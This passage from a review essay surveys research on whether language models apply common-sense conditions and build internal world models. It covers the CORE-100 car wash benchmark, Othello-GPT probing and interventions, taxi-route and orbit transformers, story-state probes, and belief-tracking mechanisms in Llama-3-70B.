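| | Constrained action, condition holds | Constrained action, condition absent | Selectivity | Condition holds, car wash type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
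| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | not reported |

All ten models over-applied conditions more often than they missed them. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually chose the constrained action even when the condition was removed. It therefore ranks first on the questions where the condition holds, but fourth by selectivity. The weaker models also missed conditions, mostly of the car wash type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

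DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly above the raters, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.82 to 0.92, so this is effectively a tie. The raters also had an advantage, because the items were chosen using their judgments. Since at least four of five had to agree on each version, their selectivity could not have been lower than 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A new group of people would probably score below the raters' 0.867. Even against that figure, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could be tied with the raters, given their confidence intervals. The other six models were clearly less selective.

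Most models usually changed their answer when the couch became a lamp, though nothing in the question says that a couch is too heavy to carry. This suggests that they don't merely respond to the most prominent words. A sceptic could reply that "couch" often appears near "van" or "truck" in ordinary text, so a model could make the change without any grasp of weight. Levesque and colleagues tried to keep such associations out of their schemas, but the construction rules for CORE-100 contain no similar safeguard.

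The results also give reason to doubt that these models have ordinary common sense. A person who knows why a car must be at the car wash to be washed also knows why it need not be there for a gift card, but several models often got one of the two wrong. Li and colleagues make claims only about the models' behaviour, not their internal workings.

### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

Some early studies reported that better instructions solved the car wash question. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered correctly without such instructions, but did in 85% of 20 trials when told to set out the situation, task, action and result in turn. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that the newer Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials with these instructions, but in at most 30% when they were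 part of a long prompt written for a real product. Qwen3-8B, given the same format, wrongly answered "walk" every time.

All 100 of Sonnet 4.6's correct answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, which is better evidence than the word "drive" alone. But neither study included a question whose right answer was "walk", so a prompt that made the model mention the car every time would have looked just as successful.

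Li and colleagues tested three similar prompts with four models, on both versions of each pair. Only one of the 12 prompt-model combinations reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. A fourth prompt instructed the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was missing. It cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53 but barely changed its accuracy on questions where the condition held.

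Automatic grading can introduce the same bias. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 a marking guide that described the condition, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong on questions where the condition no longer applied. With a guide that left the condition out, it made no errors.

### Facts that a model has but does not use

A model might miss a condition because it lacks the relevant fact, or because it has the fact and doesn't apply it. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) investigated this with 1,145 requests that rest on an impossible assumption, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The requests include numbers that could lead the model to start calculating. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, but it noticed the problem and refused to go along with it in only 54.8% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which ranked first on CORE-100,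 did so in 14.4%.

The two results are compatible because CORE-100 offers a workable option, while Wu and colleagues' test requires the model to reject the user's whole plan. Wu and colleagues also chose requests that a strong model had already failed on, so the percentages don't show how often such failures happen in everyday use. Their test doesn't include matching requests in which the assumption is sound, so a model that objected to everything would do well. The newest models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from April 2026, and later models may do better.

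For four of the models, the researchers returned to cases in which the model had mentioned the problem but carried out the request anyway. When they asked about the underlying fact without the misleading task, each model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. This suggests that the models had the knowledge but failed to act on it. The follow-up provides little evidence about requests that models carried out without noticing anything wrong, because it did not include those cases.

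Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, looked for the missing information inside two open-weight models. Using probes, they could predict whether the condition applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied a pattern of activity from a prompt that stated the condition into the model as it processed the version that left it unstated. This moved the log-odds in Qwen3-14B by 6.4 towards the correct answer, with little effect on questions where the condition was absent, but it had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

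GPT-OSS-20B may therefore carry the information without using it. The study used an earlier set of items derived from the 500-prompt benchmark, in which the paired versions often differ in length and wording as well as in the condition. A probe could score well by detecting those other differences. The experiment on Qwen3-14B is more persuasive than the probes because it changed the model's preference mainly where the condition applied.

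## Small models trained on games and routes

Nobody can fully specify the situation that an everyday question describes, so it is hard to be sure what a probe has detected. But a short program can work out the exact position in a board game from the moves. Some researchers therefore train small networks on artificial worlds whose true state they know at every step. The networks learn to predict the next token, as language models do, with game moves or turns on a route as the tokens instead of words. The researchers can also choose exactly what the training data includes and hold some of it back.

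### A network that has only seen lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so a disc may change colour many times after it is placed.

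In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token (the four centre squares are full from the start). The network never received a board, any rules, or the information that C4 is next to C5, and its training didn't reward winning.

The researchers trained one version on championship games from a collection of about 140,000 and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. They checked how often the network's most probable next move was illegal in games it had not seen. The error rate was 0.01% for the version trained on random games and 5.17% for the championship version, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

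To test for memorization, the researchers removed every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the random training data. This excluded a quarter of all possible games. The retrained network's error rate was still only 0.02%, although it had seen none of the test games. It may have seen some of the same positions, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

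### Reading the board and changing it

Li and colleagues next trained probes to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong for at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer were wrong for as few as 1.7%, but these are small neural networks and might have computed the board from traces of the moves. When applied to a network with random weights, however, they were wrong for about 26% of squares, which suggests that training the network had produced the information.

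They then intervened on the board that the probe had read. To turn a white disc on E6 black, for example, they repeatedly adjusted the network's activity x:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, and α sets the size of each step. Training uses the same procedure to adjust a network's weights, but here only the activity changes.

For each altered board with N legal moves, the researchers took the network's N most probable moves and counted the legal moves left out plus the illegal moves included. Over 1,000 boards, the network averaged 0.12 of these mistakes, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. They also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the intervention reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards can't have appeared in the training games, so the network must have derived the legal moves from the squares it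 represented. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone that the network uses its representation of the board.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, retell an analogy by Kenneth Li. A crow overhears two people calling out their Othello moves and starts to call out legal moves too. The players find seeds on its perch, laid out like their board, and when they rearrange the seeds, the crow's next call is legal only in the new position. The seeds stay where someone puts them, but in an example that Li and colleagues show, when they altered a square in Othello-GPT's internal board, the next layer changed it back. The intervention worked best when they repeated it over five layers. Othello-GPT seems to keep reconstructing the board from the moves rather than storing it in one place.

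### Mine and yours

The linear probes' failure turned out to depend on the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, put the error rate of these probes below 10%, and Beckmann and Queloz describe the probes' accuracy as near-perfect.

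Storing the board this way makes sense because on every turn the network must find lines of the opponent's discs that end in one of the player's own. If it records ownership rather than colour, it can use the same procedure for both players. This would also explain the earlier result. A pattern that stands for a black disc on one turn stands for a white disc on the next, so a linear probe trained on "black" and "white" across all turns cannot find a consistent pattern. Researchers can miss a representation by describing it in the wrong terms, so a negative probe result is weak evidence that the information is absent.

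Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's internal board, for instance by erasing a disc, and the predicted moves changed to fit the new board. But the network relied less on its board in the last moves of a game. The researchers suggested that simpler rules become good enough when few empty squares are left.

The Othello work grew out of an earlier experiment with chess. In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues trained language models on chess games and found that the models predicted legal moves accurately and appeared to track the board, but did not examine how the models represented it. Yuan and Søgaard cite Karvonen's 2024 study among later investigations of board states in chess and other games. Beckmann and Queloz point out that chess is easier to track in one respect, because pieces don't change colour, so someone who knows the moves can easily tell that there is, for example, a black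 knight on D4.

### Seven models and the amount of data

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the Othello experiment with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, all seven predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. Earlier training on ordinary language did not generally help and often made the results worse.

Because probes can pick up accidental correlations, the researchers also compared the networks directly, looking for a linear mapping from one network's internal activity to another's. They report accuracy of up to 99%, even without giving the method matched pairs of states from the two networks, and conclude that the networks had learned very similar features of the board. They consider this considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided. It is good evidence that the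 original result was not peculiar to one network. It is weaker evidence that the shared features represent the board, since two networks trained on the same games might also resemble each other because both encode the recent moves.

The networks also needed the full 20 million random games to play almost perfectly. GPT-2, trained from scratch, made illegal predictions 13.6% of the time after 200,000 games and 10.4% after 2 million. Even with the full set, error rates for the models trained from scratch rose to between 2.8% and 5.5% when the researchers asked for two moves at a time. That would be surprising if the models had learned an exact rule for updating the board.

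### Taxi routes and an impossible map

Legal predictions can be weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and always gives each column a probability of 1/7 would still make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

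The researchers therefore compared longer continuations. If two sequences lead to the same state, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, and the model should distinguish the two, even if the difference appears only many steps later. A model that recovers the world exactly would pass both tests.

The researchers applied these tests to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. The start and end points came from real taxi rides, but they generated the routes themselves on a map of 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence named the start and destination and then listed the directions, such as "east" and "north". Some models trained on shortest routes, some on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths to mimic traffic, and some on random walks. In the table, 1 is a perfect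 score.

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds current intersection | Same state, same continuations | Different states, distinguishing continuations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The models were good by practical standards. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that were not in its training data. But when two routes with the same destination led to the same intersection, it usually allowed different continuations after each.

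The researchers also reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk model generated. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new street only when a route could not otherwise fit. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. Occasional errors could not explain this, because a map reconstructed from correct routes, with random errors added at the model's error rate, was much closer to the real one.

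Next, they forced the models to take detours by replacing some of their chosen turns with other legal turns. Replacing 1% of turns reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to about two-thirds for the model trained on shortest routes. The model trained on random walks still found a valid route at least half the time when 75% of its turns were replaced, even though its implied map was the impossible one just described. An incoherent map therefore does not by itself mean that a model will navigate badly.

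The training data for the model trained on shortest routes contained no wrong turns, so the detours were unlike anything in it. The last column of the table is also a slightly unfair measure of this model. The test counts a turn as allowed only if the model gives it a probability of at least 1%, and a model trained on shortest routes could reasonably give a legal but pointless turn less than that. The low score for equivalent routes is harder to explain away, because the shortest remaining route depends only on where the taxi is and where it is going.

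Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed both and produced near-perfect games even when the researchers forced unexpected moves. The championship version failed both and did poorly after unexpected moves, although the two versions looked similar on the usual checks of legality and internal board state. Random data include many situations that experts or efficient drivers avoid, which may be why models trained on them learn more about the rules. But the random data were also far more plentiful for both Othello and driving, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

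### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

A later study tested whether a model that predicts planetary orbits has learned why planets move as they do. Johannes Kepler described the orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later derived them from a law of gravity that applies far beyond planets:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

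In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, gave each interval a token, and had the transformer predict the next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

To find out what the network had learned, the researchers trained it further on small sets of examples from new tasks and examined how it generalized. If it organized orbits by the bodies' masses, relative positions and velocities, it should easily learn new quantities that depend on these. But it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. It also predicted forces badly after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system. When the researchers trained it on the force in 10,000 solar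 systems and searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they got a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance.

These formulas do not show that the network contained five laws of gravity. A program that searches for formulas always returns one, and if the predictions are poor, the formula will vary from sample to sample. The comparison also favored the reference model, which recovered the correct law but received the true masses, while the transformer had only positions. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions carry little information about it. Still, the force on any one planet should vary with the inverse square of its distance from the sun, whatever the planet's mass, and the network did not reliably learn even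 this.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to this study, attributes part of the failure to how positions were turned into tokens. Each token stands for an interval of positions, and the tokens for neighbouring intervals start out as unrelated symbols. Tests with a linear probe showed that the trained network had recovered the order of the intervals only roughly (R² of 0.86). Without accurate positions, the network could not compute distances, let alone forces.

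Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler version of the problem, using exact coordinates instead of tokens and adding random noise to the inputs to make the predictions more stable. The result depended on how many earlier positions the network could use. With up to 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

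Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)(Δt)²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. With a longer history, the network can fit an ellipse instead, and networks that did so predicted more accurately.

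So a network can fail a test for Newton's world model because it has learned Kepler's. Accurate prediction did not favour the deeper theory here. The networks represented force precisely only when the researchers, who knew how little input Newtonian mechanics needs, gave them no more than that. Liu and colleagues probed their networks but did not intervene on them, and the networks predicted coordinates rather than tokens. The results therefore suggest why the original network failed, but do not show that it had a coherent model.

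### A correct board from many local rules

Something similar may be true of Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and others, which found that an Othello model's internal computations were "bags of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model. On this view, the network has many narrow rules that together give the right answer in nearly all positions. For example, one rule might be that if the opponent has just played D3, and the player to move owned D4 and the opponent D5, then D4 now belongs to the opponent. A network could learn hundreds of such rules where a programmer would write a single one for all squares and directions.

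In the orbit study, the researchers also took a network that had learned to predict Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. Its boards often contained errors, but the legal moves on a wrong board frequently matched those on the correct one. The network seemed to recover only as much of the board as it needed for the next move. The researchers also tested transformers and four other types of network on new tasks in which every board had an arbitrary label. All of them tended to treat two different boards more alike if the same moves were legal on both.

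These results are compatible with the work on belief states, in which small transformers represented states differently even when their next-token forecasts were the same. A network can represent a distinction that has little influence on how it learns a new task. The probes in that work measured which distinctions were present, while these experiments measured what the network relied on when generalizing from a few examples.

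The same distinction helps reconcile Othello-GPT's board with its supposed lack of a coherent world model. To find a legal move, the network has to work out the current board from the list of moves, then work out which moves are legal on that board. Li and colleagues bypassed the first step by writing a new board into the network, and showed that the second step works even on impossible boards. Their interventions provide no evidence about whether the network computes the board with one general rule or many local ones. Either could produce a nearly perfect board after training on 20 million games.

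In the taxi model trained on shortest routes, a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time, but the model allowed different continuations from the same intersection depending on the route taken to it. The model carried information about its location without using it consistently in its predictions.

Othello-GPT, when trained on random games, clearly represents the state of the board and uses that representation. A world model must also represent how the state changes, and whether Othello-GPT does this depends on whether a large collection of rules about particular squares counts as such a representation. Having these rules instead of a general one makes almost no difference to predicting legal moves, but it could matter a great deal on a larger board, where only a general rule would still apply.

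### From a world model to understanding

Beckmann and Queloz argue that some language models have a form of understanding, by which they mean grasping how things are connected. They distinguish three kinds. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts and may track how those facts change. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with the rule behind them. They present Othello-GPT as an example of state-of-the-world understanding.

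The researchers consider a sceptic's objection that jet streams can be found in a climate model's output, though nobody would say the model understands them. They reply that a linear probe can easily read the board from Othello-GPT, that the patterns for neighbouring squares are arranged somewhat like the board, and that changing the represented board changes the moves. The last point is the strongest answer to the sceptic. The spatial arrangement is weaker evidence, because they did not test whether the network uses it and a fainter version appeared even in a network with random weights.

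Beckmann and Queloz also argue that the network treats the board as a connected system. They point out that changing distant squares affected the championship version's predictions, much as an expert's choice of move depends on the whole board. But this version failed the consistency tests of Vafa and colleagues. Its sensitivity to distant squares may reflect a grasp of strategy, or may just mean that irrelevant details influence its predictions.

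Their example of principled understanding is a small transformer that learned to add numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 55 + 71 gives 13. For a long time it was right on the sums in its training data and mostly wrong on others, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it became almost perfect on both. Researchers found that it treated each number as an angle and combined angles with standard trigonometric formulas, such as

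cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

Angles repeat after a full circle, so the remainder comes out automatically. The network had replaced a memorized table with a procedure that worked for every sum within its limited range. This shows that next-token training can sometimes produce a general rule. Here it did so only when training also penalized large weights, which favoured a simple solution.

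Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, accepts that such networks have meaningful representations and use them, but asks what else follows from this. Two systems could have the same correct map of six places and the same method for finding routes. Both could answer every question about the map, including new ones. But if they then received reports about which places are connected in a new environment, one might build a new map from the reports while the other kept using the old one. No test on the original map could reveal this difference.

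Wu applies the argument to AI researcher Andrew Ng's claim that the Othello work shows language models build world models and, in a qualified sense, understand the world. In Wu's view, the interventions show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but not that the trained network could work out the rules of another game from examples. The training process produced the board representation, and the finished network may only be able to use it.

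This is a sound objection to one inference, and Wu does not claim that any particular network lacks the further ability. Wu's map users can answer any question about their map, which makes them more capable than Othello-GPT has been shown to be. When Vafa and colleagues gave networks new questions about the Othello board, such as whether black had more discs than white, results varied, and the networks that generalized according to the board did better. A network may therefore represent the board in a way that serves one purpose but is of limited use for others. Othello-GPT has some understanding of Othello boards if understanding means keeping accurate track of a changing situation and acting on it. The experiments do not establish that it can also use that knowledge for new purposes or learn comparable things afresh, which a stricter definition of understanding would require.

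### What small models can show about large ones

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the claim that training on sequences alone can never produce more than statistics about which tokens follow which. It does not show how often large language models build representations of what their training text describes, and Beckmann and Queloz compare it to a fruit fly. An Othello board has 64 squares with three possible states each, and the moves fully determine its state. Text describes an open-ended world, often inaccurately, and leaves out most of what is happening. Few of the situations it describes are covered nearly as thoroughly as 20 million games cover Othello.

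The small networks' failures don't readily generalize to large language models either. The orbit network had to infer Newton's law from positions alone, whereas a large language model was trained on many textbooks that state it. The large model might state the law correctly but apply it badly, which would be a different fault with a different cause. Large models can also write out intermediate steps, which none of these small networks did.

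The methods used to study these small models apply to large language models better than the results do. Vafa and colleagues ran their consistency tests on several large models from 2024 and earlier, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1. Researchers have since found that large models represent places and dates internally, and the taxi models give reason to ask whether large models also use that information consistently.

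## What has been found inside full-scale language models

Researchers can work out the exact board position in an Othello game from its moves, but ordinary text has no comparable record to check a model against. Studies of full-scale language models therefore mostly use short artificial stories or well-documented facts, such as the location of a city. Researchers can then check whether a model's internal activity contains the right information, and whether changing that activity changes the output as predicted.

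### Beakers, chests and cities

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) looked for the state of a story inside BART and T5, two transformers trained only on text. In their example, a room contains a chest with a key in it. After "You pick up the key", the chest is empty, although the sentence does not mention the chest. A model that recorded only the literal content of each sentence would not represent this change.

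The researchers used two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of several beakers, then give instructions to pour, drain or mix them. TextWorld texts come from a simple text adventure in which a player opens containers and picks things up. The researchers trained the models to continue such texts, then froze the models and trained linear probes to classify statements such as "the chest is open". The table shows how often the probes got everything right about one item, and how often about the whole situation.

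| | Alchemy, one beaker | Alchemy, whole state | TextWorld, one object or pair | TextWorld, whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| T5, no extra training on these texts | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Network trained only on these texts | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| Network with random weights | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

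A probe on a network with random weights already scores 64.9% on single beakers, so the high scores there are less impressive than they look. The scores for whole states differ much more between networks, and they suggest that most of the information comes from pretraining. But they are low for such easy texts, and even in TextWorld the probe failed to recover the complete situation almost half the time.

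In Alchemy, the information about a beaker's final contents was at the words that first described the beaker. This is possible because BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so activity at an early word can reflect later instructions. Most current chat models process text only forwards. Their activity at "the first beaker" cannot change when a later sentence empties the beaker, so they must combine the facts in some other way.

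Gurnee and Tegmark looked for knowledge of the real world instead of a story. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), they gave Llama 2 base models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, the names of places, people and works. They recorded the activity at the last token of each name and fitted a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. The probe's weights W minimize

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

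A holds the recorded activity, with one row per name, and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The first term measures the probe's error. The second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidental patterns, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Gurnee and Tegmark found that such probes could recover approximate locations and dates. These were base models, so post-training cannot explain the result.

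However, a rough map does not require a sophisticated model. People tend to mention nearby towns together, so even a table of which place names occur in the same documents contains some geography. The probes also do not show whether the models use their maps. A model might encode the latitudes of Lyon and Marseille but still rely on a memorized sentence when asked which city is further north.

Beckmann and Queloz explain that probes often succeed because a network has to compress what it reads to predict text from a complicated source, and an efficient compression will correlate with facts about that source. On the accounts they favour, a correlate is a representation only if it plays a causal role in the model's behaviour and helps explain why the model succeeds. The activity that probes found in GPT-OSS-20B on the car wash question may have been only a correlate, since altering it hardly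 affected the answer.

### Emptying a beaker from inside

Li and colleagues also ran an intervention on Alchemy. They wrote two texts in which the beakers started with the same contents. The first ended with an instruction that emptied beaker 1, and the second with one that emptied beaker 2. They then took the model's activity for the first text and replaced the part at the description of beaker 2 with the corresponding part from the second text. Neither text had produced this combination, but if the activity represents the beakers' contents, it should now represent both beakers as empty.

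They had the models generate the next instruction and checked whether it made sense if both beakers were empty. For T5, 75.4% of the instructions did, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the two unaltered texts. For BART, the figure was 57.7%, compared with 20.4% and 16.1%. The models therefore used the information, though imperfectly. With unaltered activity, about 90% of T5's instructions were consistent with its text having emptied one beaker. The experiment used computer-generated instructions and only a few beakers, and it did not test whether the models' ordinary mistakes come from errors in the represented state.

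Researchers have also intervened on more abstract concepts in larger models. In a 2024 study discussed by Beckmann and Queloz, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of "features", which are patterns of activity that each respond to a recognizable topic or property. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the input named it, described it, used another language or showed a picture. Its strongest responses came only when the input involved that bridge, so it was not simply a feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form.

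This shows that the feature can control what the model writes about. It is weaker evidence of how the model normally uses the feature, because activity ten times the maximum never occurs in ordinary use.

### How a model finds out what Bob believes

The behavioural tests of theory of mind could not show whether a model has one procedure for tracking beliefs or many separate heuristics. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, addressed this by following the computation through Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers. They wrote simple stories from templates, such as this one:

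*Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer. Then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee.*

The model has to say what one character in a story believes a container holds. The prompt includes the rules, among them that a character has beliefs only about actions that the character performed or could observe, and that the answer is otherwise "unknown". The model answered 95% of these questions correctly, and 92% when the story also included who could see whom.

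To find the answer, the model has to connect Carla, the cup and coffee. Transformers move information between tokens by attention. At each token, the network computes a list of numbers called a query, and at each earlier token a list called a key. How strongly the later token t draws on the earlier token s is proportional to

exp(q·k / √d)

where q is the query at t, k is the key at s, q·k is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and d is their length. A close match between query and key makes attention copy information from s to t.

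The researchers proposed that the model uses this mechanism as a system of pointers, in the following steps:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and coffee are all second.
2. It copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", next to the drink's own mark.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the end of the prompt. They match the marks stored at "coffee", so attention retrieves the drink's mark, which is "second drink".
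4. The model uses "second drink" to look back again, and this time retrieves the word "coffee".

The paper calls steps 3 and 4 the binding lookback and the answer lookback. Postponing the retrieval makes sense because the model reads only forwards. The question comes after the facts, so the model stores the facts in a form it can search at later tokens.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the proposed mechanism predicts an odd result. Suppose the answer in the original story is "coffee", the second drink. In another story, Carla acts first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the model's activity at the final token from the tea story into the coffee story. If that activity contained the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it contained only the pointer "first drink", the model should retrieve the first drink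 from the original story and output "beer", which is the wrong answer to both questions.

Both results occurred, but at different depths. Copying the activity from layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while copying it after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases tested. Between those layers, the model evidently replaced the pointer with the word.

The researchers tested the earlier steps in similar ways. They reversed the order of the two sentences, which kept the same words but changed which drink came first. When they swapped the activity at the drinks to match this change, at layers 33 to 38, the answer changed from "coffee" to "beer". In another experiment, they changed the order marks at the characters and containers. This redirected the answer only if they also kept the activity at the drinks fixed. Otherwise both copies of the marks changed together, so they still matched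 and led to the original drink, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

| Layers | Where | What the activity contains |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | characters and containers | their order marks |
| 33–38 | drinks | the marks for character, container and drink |
| 34–52 | final token | the mark of the correct drink |
| after 56 | final token | the correct drink |

### When one character can see another

In the basic stories, Bob and Carla don't know about each other's actions. Another version adds "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." The model should now answer that Bob believes the cup contains coffee.

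Prakash and colleagues compared stories in which the character asked about could see the other character with stories in which that character could not. When they copied activity from a "can observe" story into a "cannot observe" story, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. At layers 10 to 23, copying the activity at the sentences about who could see whom was enough. After layer 31, copying the activity at the question was enough. Between those ranges, they had to copy both.

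This pattern fits another lookback, in which the model forms a mark at the sentence about visibility, keeps one copy there and sends another to the question. Changing only one copy in the middle layers would leave the two mismatched. When they match, attention retrieves information that gives Bob access to what Carla did. The researchers think this information is Carla's order mark, but they call this speculation because stories with two characters could not settle the question.

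The results are strong evidence against the simpler explanation that the model answers "coffee" because the word is associated with "Carla" or "cup", since the interventions often swapped activity between identical words whose only relevant difference was their place in the story. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct gave similar results, so the mechanism is not unique to one model.

It is less clear how much of this is theory of mind. In the basic stories, a model can answer by finding who filled which container, and a character who missed an action has no belief about it rather than a false one. The added sentences state who can see what, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a closed door or a transparent bag. The lookback may be a general method for connecting facts, which the model also applies to beliefs. That would not rule out theory of mind, since people also use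 ordinary memory to work out what others believe.

Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same steps in BigToM, an existing set of more natural stories that includes false beliefs. But the patterns that carried the information in BigToM differed from those in the researchers' own stories, so the model seems to repeat the procedure without using one shared code for both sets.

All three traced models had undergone post-training. The base version of Qwen2.5-14B answered 86.5% of the basic questions correctly but only 43.3% of those about visibility, compared with 96.2% and 91.2% after post-training. Some of that gap may come from the base model's difficulty following instructions. The tracing therefore shows how these products work, but not how much of the mechanism came from next-token prediction alone.

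In an earlier study of whether models separate belief from fact, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true according to a character, and whether it was true according to an observer who knew everything. According to Prakash and colleagues, simple linear probes could read the beliefs of different agents, and interventions on this activity substantially changed the model's performance. The lookback experiments add an account of how a model arrives at an answer.

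### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a substitute that computes using features, and diagrammed which features contributed to which others on a given prompt. They then tested the diagrams by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

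One prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram contained two routes to the answer. One led directly from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin". In the other, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

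That result is hard to explain if the model had only stored an association between Dallas and Austin. It shows that the model represented Texas as an intermediate step, in a form that could be combined with a separate request for a capital. The model did this while computing a single next token, without writing that step down.

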